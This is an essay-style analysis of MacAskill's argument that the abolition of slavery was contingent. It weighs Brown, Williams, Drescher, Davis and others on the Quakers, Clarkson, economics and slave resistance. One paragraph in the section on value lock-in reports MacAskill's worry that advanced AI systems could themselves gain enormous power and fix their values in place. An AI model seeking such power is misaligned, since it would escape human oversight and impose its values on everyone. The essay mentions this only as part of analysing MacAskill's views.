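MacAskill cautiously concludes that there is merit both in Eltis's view and in the view that abolition depended entirely on one campaign. In his notes, he also gives rough odds. He imagines rerunning history many times, each time until technology reaches today's level, and thinks it more likely than not that at least 1 percent of humanity would then be enslaved in between ten and ninety of the reruns.

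One percent is a low threshold. About 0.5 percent of people today are in forced labour or forced marriage, according to a count he cites elsewhere in the notes, although slavery is illegal everywhere. Since his definition of slavery doesn't depend on the law, a world with twice that share might meet the threshold even if every country had banned slavery. A claim based on this threshold is much weaker than the chapter's closing suggestion that the modern world could have had widespread, legal slavery.

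MacAskill calls a change contingent if, without a small number of specific actions, it would not have happened "for a very long time, or ever". That definition combines a claim about when abolition happened with one about whether it would have happened at all. Where it began is a third question, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

There is a strong case that the timing of abolition was contingent. The British Parliament passed emancipation in 1833, but the historian Michael Taylor thinks it could have taken decades longer. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years. Two of the most important campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, were dead by 1838, and Taylor suggests the cause might have stalled without them.

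There is also some reason to think the first campaign could have begun elsewhere or among other people. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown describes evangelical preachers who turned against slavery because planters would not let them preach to slaves. He thinks they might have provided another route to abolition if there had been no Quakers. He has also said that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even if the colonies had stayed British. But every alternative route makes it less likely that abolition would never have happened, so evidence that the campaign could have begun elsewhere counts against the boldest version of MacAskill's claim.

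The claim that abolition might never have happened has the least evidence. Brown sees no reason why slavery could not have continued into the early twentieth century without the campaigns. That is a claim about delay, and for slavery to have survived to the present day, it would have had to last another hundred years without anything else ending it. MacAskill's best evidence is how slowly slavery ended even under pressure. Ethiopia abolished it in 1942, Saudi Arabia and Yemen in 1962, and Mauritania in 1980. These cases suggest that slavery does not automatically disappear as the rest of the world modernizes, though they can't show how long it would have lasted in Britain's colonies.

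### Benezet carries the argument out of the meeting

Philadelphia Friends had banned slaveholding to settle what it meant to be a Quaker. Brown says they were not trying to change anyone else at first. Anthony Benezet, the schoolteacher who may have drafted the epistle of 1754, did the most to turn their rule into a public cause.

Benezet began teaching Black pupils at his home in the evenings around 1750, and in 1770 he persuaded Quakers to open a school for them. He told his readers that he had found as much variety of talent among Black pupils as among white ones. From 1759 he published pamphlets against slavery and the slave trade and mailed them throughout the colonies and to England. He also wrote to people who could spread the argument, including Granville Sharp, who fought for Black people's freedom in the English courts, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who borrowed heavily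 from Benezet for a pamphlet. According to Brown, Benezet's writings were the template for most antislavery publications for two decades.

English Quakers were slower to act. They congratulated the American Quakers on giving up slaves, which was easy to do because there were few slaves in England. When the Americans asked them to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the richer and better-connected English Quakers refused. They did not want to draw attention to themselves by attacking a business the empire depended on.

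### What the American Revolution changed

In *Moral Capital*, Brown tries to explain why a movement against slavery began in Britain in the late 1780s and not before. Disapproval was already common, so it can't explain the timing. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks most people know to be cruel and do anyway. He considers it normal for people to notice a wrong, feel bad and carry on, so on his view historians have to explain why anyone acted.

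Brown argues that the quarrel between Britain and its colonies made slavery a politically useful issue. Claiming the rights of Englishmen did little to help the colonists, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution, so they appealed to natural rights. Benezet and other Quakers then asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked the rebels as slaveholders who talked about liberty, and the rebels answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone on either side proposed freeing the slaves. But blaming someone for slavery meant treating it as a wrong rather than a fact of life, and opposing it became a way to look virtuous, which is the "moral capital" of Brown's title.

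Britain's defeat in the American Revolutionary War, which ended in 1783, made some of the British elite wonder what had gone wrong with their empire, and a few began to ask about the slave trade. The defeat also split the slaveholders. Brown argues that if the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, planters in Virginia and Jamaica would have formed one lobby, and few British politicians would have risked another imperial crisis over slavery, since the colonists had been furious even about the Tea Act, which lowered the duty on tea.

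This counterfactual is plausible, and it explains the timing better than a gradual improvement in moral feeling does. But it cannot be tested, as Brown admits. A united empire would have had a stronger planter lobby, but it would also have included Benezet and the Philadelphia Quakers, and its Parliament could have legislated for all the colonies at once.

### The London committee and British law

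In 1783, as the American war was ending, English Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. Two years later Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He took much of his evidence from Benezet's *Some Historical Account of Guinea* (1771). He won the prize and could not stop thinking about the subject. James Phillips, a Quaker printer, published the essay in English.

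In May 1787 twelve men formed the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. Nine were Quakers, including Phillips, and the other three included Clarkson and Sharp. Quakers had a nationwide network of Friends who could distribute the society's literature, and Clarkson, an Anglican, could speak for it in places where a Quaker would have met suspicion. Brown considers Clarkson the first to imagine a national public movement against the trade. The society campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself, and many abolitionists expected that slavery would slowly decline once the supply of captives stopped.

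The petitions that followed astonished the slaveholders' side. Stephen Fuller, the London agent for Jamaica's planters, remarked that the petitions were "stating no grievance or injury of any kind" to the people who signed them.

Even so, the campaign needed twenty years and a change of government to win its first major victory. William Pitt died in 1806, and the ministry that replaced his included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. The new ministry had not come to office because of the slave trade, but abolishing it was one of the few things its members could agree on. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, and the government fell the same year. Emancipation followed a similar pattern. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote for reasons unconnected with slavery and produced a Parliament much more open to abolitionists, which passed the emancipation law the next year. A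 rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 had also convinced many members that slavery endangered the colonies.

After 1807 British governments began pressing other countries to stop trading slaves. In 1814, when the foreign secretary seemed ready to let France resume the trade, abolitionists collected about 750,000 signatures, from roughly one adult in eight, in little more than a month. The foreign secretary then used threats and bribes to get an agreement. Britain later signed treaties with other powers and sent a naval squadron to West Africa to enforce them. MacAskill cites an estimate that the whole effort cost almost 2 percent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867.

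Brown overstates Britain's role when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and the revolution in Haiti ended slavery there before Britain had abolished either the slave trade or slavery. But British pressure clearly mattered for Portugal, France and the Netherlands, and Britain could apply it because Napoleon's defeat had left it the strongest power in the world.

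The Quakers mattered most at the start of this chain of events. Clarkson got his evidence from Benezet, and English Quakers made up most of the committee. The American crisis explains why so many others were ready to listen, and probably why English Quakers finally agreed to lobby. By 1807 the outcome depended more on who was in government, and after 1815 it depended more on the Royal Navy.

Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters because MacAskill defines contingency as dependence on a small number of specific actions. A war between Britain and thirteen colonies doesn't fit that definition, and no group of Quakers could have brought it about. If abolition depended mainly on the war, it was still far from inevitable, but the lesson for activists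 is less encouraging, because they may have to wait for a crisis that somebody else causes.

Brown's statements about how likely abolition was don't quite fit together. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", and that the least likely step was the start of a movement. Once a movement existed, he thinks, laws against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says that abolition was not inevitable, but that he is not calling it "unlikely or highly contingent". MacAskill quotes a passage from *Moral Capital* that calls the British movement "a historical accident", but reports in his notes that Brown has taken back the word "accident" because the movement had many causes. Brown seems most confident that the British movement was unlikely to begin, which is a narrower claim than that slavery might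 have lasted until now.

### Moral entrepreneurs and value lock-in

MacAskill calls Lay the model of a "moral entrepreneur", a person who thinks hard about morality, acts on the conclusions and accepts ridicule for it. "We should aspire to be weirdos like him," he writes in the same passage, which Schliesser (2022) quotes in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*. MacAskill keeps a print of Lay beside his monitor, as some abolitionist Quakers kept one in their homes. He also recommends the slogan "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour", which describes Benezet and Woolman much better than it does Lay.

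The lesson fits 1738 better than 1788. Lay lost his membership and most of his welcome among Friends. Fifty years later, someone in Nottingham who signed a petition against the slave trade risked almost nothing and gained a reputation for virtue. By Brown's account, Clarkson hoped to make his name through the cause. It may take someone like Lay to raise an issue when nobody wants to hear about it, but the British campaign grew large because opposing the slave trade had become respectable.

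MacAskill cares how contingent values are because he thinks a future event could fix one set of them in place for a very long time, which he calls value lock-in. His main concern is advanced AI. He told 80,000 Hours that it could concentrate enormous power in one company, one country or the AI systems themselves, whose values might then shape everything that followed. In 2022 he put the chance of lock-in this century at more than 10 percent.

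## What historians dispute: profit, resistance and the role of individuals

MacAskill's argument fails if something other than the British campaign would have ended slavery anyway. The main candidates are economic change and the resistance of enslaved people. Several of his critics think he dismissed economic change too quickly and left out most of the resistance.

### Williams and the profits of slavery

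Eric Williams, who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, described *Capitalism and Slavery* as "strictly an economic study". He argued first that the slave trade and the plantations supplied much of the capital for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and second that industrial Britain then destroyed slavery because it was no longer profitable. Williams thought American independence had begun a permanent decline in the British Caribbean. Poor soil, debt and inefficient labour left the islands dependent on a protected British market, which they oversupplied with sugar. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and he explained emancipation in 1833 in the same way.

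The claim about decline has fared badly. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher tested it against overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on. David Brion Davis summarized the results in a 1988 review for The New York Review of Books. England's imports from the British West Indies and its exports to them both rose sharply in value from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after Parliament banned the slave trade. Britain had also recently acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which still had rich, uncultivated land. Drescher called the ban "econocide" because he thought it sacrificed a thriving business.

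Williams may also have mistaken an effect for a cause, because part of the islands' later weakness resulted from the ban on the slave trade. After 1807 British planters could no longer import Africans to replace slaves who died. By 1834 the slave population had fallen by about 25 percent in the new sugar colonies and 11 percent in Jamaica, while planters in Cuba and Brazil went on importing people.

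Drescher's critics have some replies. Davis pointed out that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were declining. The troubles of older colonies such as Barbados may have shaped that impression. Brown also slightly overstates the case when he says the movement arose at the slave trade's height. Daunton (2023) puts the peak of British slave trading in 1751–75, when British ships carried 832,047 people. The London committee did not meet until 1787, although a trade past its peak can still make a great deal of money.

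Williams's claim about the origins of industrial capital has held up better, although historians disagree about how much. Manisha Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* (2019), thinks his account of slavery's central role in early capitalism has held up. Davis was more cautious in 1988. He accepted that plantations contributed significantly to Europe's growth, but reported that economic historians doubted that plantations had supplied a major share of industry's capital.

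*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, accuses MacAskill of turning Williams into a straw man. It objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with "the strong version" of Williams's thesis. But Blackburn wrote this in *The Making of New World Slavery*, and probably meant Williams's claim about industrial capital. A historian can accept that claim and reject the one about decline, as Sinha does. The essay makes a better point when it says that the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of Williams's book, because the economic explanations that survived Drescher's work are about how capitalism affected people's interests and ideas.

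### Class interest or habits learned in markets

Planters who were making money had no financial reason to free anyone, so continued profits rule out the theory that they gave up slavery because it was a bad investment. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave it up for that reason. Drescher's figures are also strong evidence against the theory that Britain as a whole no longer needed its sugar islands. But Parliament ended British slavery over the slaveholders' protests, and economic change could have altered what voters and politicians wanted even while the plantations stayed as profitable as ever.

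This could have happened through a change in how British employers thought about work. In the seventeenth century and much of the eighteenth, many of them believed that only low wages and harsh vagrancy laws would make the poor work. David Eltis argues that by the late eighteenth century employers were finding that people would work harder for higher wages if there were things they wanted to buy. Slave-grown sugar, tobacco and cotton were among the first such goods. Forced labour then began to look counterproductive as well as cruel. Davis thought a developed version of this theory could rescue some of Williams's insights.

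Davis had offered his own version in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). Many leading English Quakers were bankers, merchants and manufacturers who worried about discipline among their own workers. Davis argued that the antislavery movement, by condemning slavery as a unique evil, made wage labour look free and fair by comparison, which suited employers. He did not accuse abolitionists of planning this. He later stressed that he was explaining why British society embraced their cause, and that he had dealt with the movement's origins in an earlier book.

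Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that capitalism encouraged antislavery by changing habits of thought, and that class interest was not needed to explain the link. He started from the principle that "ought" implies "can", so people feel responsible only for suffering they believe they could prevent. *Suffering strangers* (2005) illustrates this with Haskell's example of a starving stranger. Most people know that someone far away is starving and that they could fly there with food, yet they don't feel like killers for staying at home. If they could save the stranger by pressing a button, they would have no excuse for not doing it. A new way of acting at a distance can therefore create a new duty. Haskell thought long-distance trade had this effect in the eighteenth century because it taught people to keep promises, trace remote consequences and trust that they could affect events overseas, until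 slavery in the Caribbean began to look like something they could stop.

Both theories imply that antislavery should have flourished wherever capitalism did, but it didn't. Sinha points out that the Dutch took part in early capitalism as fully as the British but never developed a strong antislavery tradition. Neither did the American South, despite its busy markets in cotton and enslaved people. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, adds that merchants and industrialists in France and Catalonia sided with slavery, although Davis's theory implies they should have opposed it.

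Stamatov also tests Haskell's argument against the merchants who ran the British slave trade. After 1750 anyone could invest in a voyage, and these traders were among the most sophisticated businessmen of their time. They argued in public about abuses and corruption in the trade but never mentioned the suffering of the captives, and none of them joined the abolitionists. This is weaker evidence than the Dutch case, because slave traders had the most to lose from abolition. Haskell's argument requires only that markets made concern for distant strangers possible, and self-interest could still have suppressed that concern.

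The Quakers who started the argument against slavery don't fit Davis's picture of capitalists. Lay had been a sailor, Woolman a tailor and Benezet a teacher, and Sinha notes that their attacks on slavery were part of a wider criticism of commerce and wealth. Stamatov finds that many of the richest British Quakers accepted abolitionism only under pressure from reformers who were less involved in business. Davis could accept all this, because his theory is about why abolitionism later succeeded.

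Stamatov himself gives more weight to organizing. If capitalism had merely made people kinder, they might have been content with one of the several schemes reformers had proposed for regulating the slave trade. But the abolitionists insisted on ending the trade. Charles James Fox told the House of Commons in 1789 that a compromise would mean "regulation of robbery and restriction of murder". Stamatov suspects that many people signed petitions because their neighbours were signing. By 1833 almost 1.5 million people had petitioned for emancipation, and signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one.

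Davis complained that Drescher, who collected these figures, never explained why antislavery attracted so much more support than dozens of competing reforms. MacAskill would answer that antislavery had unusually good activists. The Dutch case partly supports him, since it suggests that a commercial economy was not enough to produce an antislavery movement.

### Revolt, war and Black abolitionists

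Schliesser objects that MacAskill credits moral change with what revolution, war and payments to slaveowners achieved. MacAskill writes at length about Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, the best-known leader of the Haitian Revolution. MacAskill partly anticipated the objection, writing that a full history of abolition would need its own book, covering the resistance of enslaved people and the work of campaigners who had escaped slavery, such as Frederick Douglass and Harriet Tubman. He says his chapter looks at "just one part of this narrative", which he chose because it seemed hardest to explain.

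That is a good reason to write a chapter about the campaign, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of an argument about whether slavery's end was inevitable. A cause that is always present and needs no special explanation might have ended slavery without the Quakers. Wyman-McCarthy notes that MacAskill distinguishes abolitionism, which mostly involved white Britons, from abolition, in which enslaved people across the Americas took part. MacAskill's boldest claim is about abolition, though most of his evidence concerns abolitionism.

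Haiti is the clearest case of slavery ending in another way. In 1791 enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. They overthrew the planters and created the first independent Black nation of modern times. Sinha calls this the only successful slave rebellion in world history. The rebellion gave enslaved people elsewhere a model and made slaveholders more determined to keep control.

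Haiti is hard to generalize from because so many other revolts failed. Brown says Europeans organized the American colonies to keep slaves under control, and that masters cut off limbs or ears as punishment. Because slavery was racial, people who escaped were easy to identify. He finds it extraordinary that anyone rebelled. Many people freed themselves by running away or founding settlements in the back country, but slavery continued around them.

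The successful revolt in Haiti also helped slaveholders elsewhere. The historian Ada Ferrer found that the destruction of Haiti's plantations was a windfall for sugar planters in Cuba, and the British islands profited too. A revolt could therefore end slavery in one colony while making it more profitable in others. To end slavery throughout the Americas by revolt, enslaved people would have had to win many times, against slaveholders who now knew that a revolt could succeed.

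Schliesser's best example is the United States, where war ended slavery. Slavery was flourishing there until the 1860s, and it is hard to see how what MacAskill calls "cooperative behaviour" would have ended it soon. But Brown thinks the antislavery movement had made slavery so divisive in American politics that some kind of crisis was likely. If so, the war resulted partly from the persuasion that MacAskill describes, and his account is incomplete rather than wrong.

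Sinha's work on Black abolitionists corrects MacAskill in a different way. She argues that Phillis Wheatley, Ignatius Sancho, Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, all writers of African descent, were a crucial part of the eighteenth-century movement, and that historians long mistook an interracial and often radical cause for a white and conservative one. According to Schliesser, MacAskill mentions Equiano and Cugoano only in passing. A fuller account of these writers would weaken his claim that the puzzle is why people who benefited from slavery attacked it, since some of its opponents had been enslaved. It would weaken his claim about contingency less, because they argued for an unpopular moral view and so are good examples of moral entrepreneurs.

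### Could someone else have replaced Clarkson?

Wyman-McCarthy's distinction between a contingent moment and the contingent choices of activists is easiest to apply to Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he began his research determined not to write about heroes, but changed his mind because movements "start with particular actors doing particular things". He thinks nobody else worked for the cause as single-mindedly as Clarkson did until 1807.

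Yet Brown also says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He thinks the American Revolution had made some kind of challenge to slavery more likely, but not necessarily a campaign against the slave trade in the 1780s. On this account, individuals determined when the challenge came and what form it took.

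MacAskill's definition of contingency is stricter, because it requires that the change would otherwise not have happened for a very long time. If another campaigner would have done Clarkson's work twenty years later, abolition was not contingent on Clarkson in that sense. The delay would still have mattered a great deal, since Eltis estimates that a legal British slave trade between 1811 and 1830 would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas.

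### How anyone could estimate the odds

In both interviews, Brown said nobody can know what would have happened without the British movement. His statements about how likely abolition was may differ partly because the odds depend on the starting date. He sees nothing in 1750 that pointed towards abolition by 1850, but the odds had improved by the time a movement existed.

It helps to split the probability into parts:

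P(abolition) = P(movement) × P(abolition if there is a movement) + P(no movement) × P(abolition if there is no movement)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1750 a British movement had a 20 percent chance of starting and, if it started, an 80 percent chance of leading to abolition in most of the world by 1950. If the chance of abolition without the movement was 10 percent, the overall chance of abolition was 24 percent (0.16 + 0.08). If the chance without the movement was 70 percent, the overall chance was 72 percent (0.16 + 0.56). Brown's research is mostly about how unlikely the movement was, but the overall chance depends much more on what would have happened without it, which historians know least about.

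Independent antislavery movements would raise that last estimate. Pennsylvania's 1780 law is not a separate case, even though it came before the London committee, because Benezet and other Pennsylvania Quakers also helped inspire the British campaign. Haiti is a better candidate, though it was a revolution rather than a movement among free people. Earlier, in the sixteenth century, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Crown's right to enslave Native Americans and helped win some limits on their forced labour. Brown points out that such early protests were about particular peoples and practices. Nobody built them into a campaign against slavery everywhere, and that long failure should lower the estimate.

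Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested looking at related causes as well. If campaigns for other oppressed groups had started independently at about the same time, some deeper social change probably caused them all. This is hard to test because the causes influenced each other. Brown thinks the women's rights movement came directly out of antislavery, and that revulsion at whipping on plantations helped turn people against whipping in the Royal Navy.

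Another question is whether slavery would have become useless. When Wiblin asked for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, Brown mentioned that slave labour was inefficient in an industrial economy and that machines might have replaced drudgery. He doubts that either would have been enough to end slavery, because owners also used slaves for sex, for display and as loyal soldiers. The typical slave in history, he says, was a girl or a child rather than a strong man. He also rejects the idea that growing wealth turns people against slavery, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. These are good reasons to think that some slavery would have outlasted the plantations, but weaker evidence that it would have remained common, or legal in most countries.

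The most useful new evidence would come from a country that had little contact with the British campaign. MacAskill's claim would look weaker if such a country industrialized and then ended slavery for its own reasons, and stronger if it grew rich and kept slavery legal for generations. There are few good candidates, because Britain was pressing other slave-trading countries to stop before most of them had industrialized.
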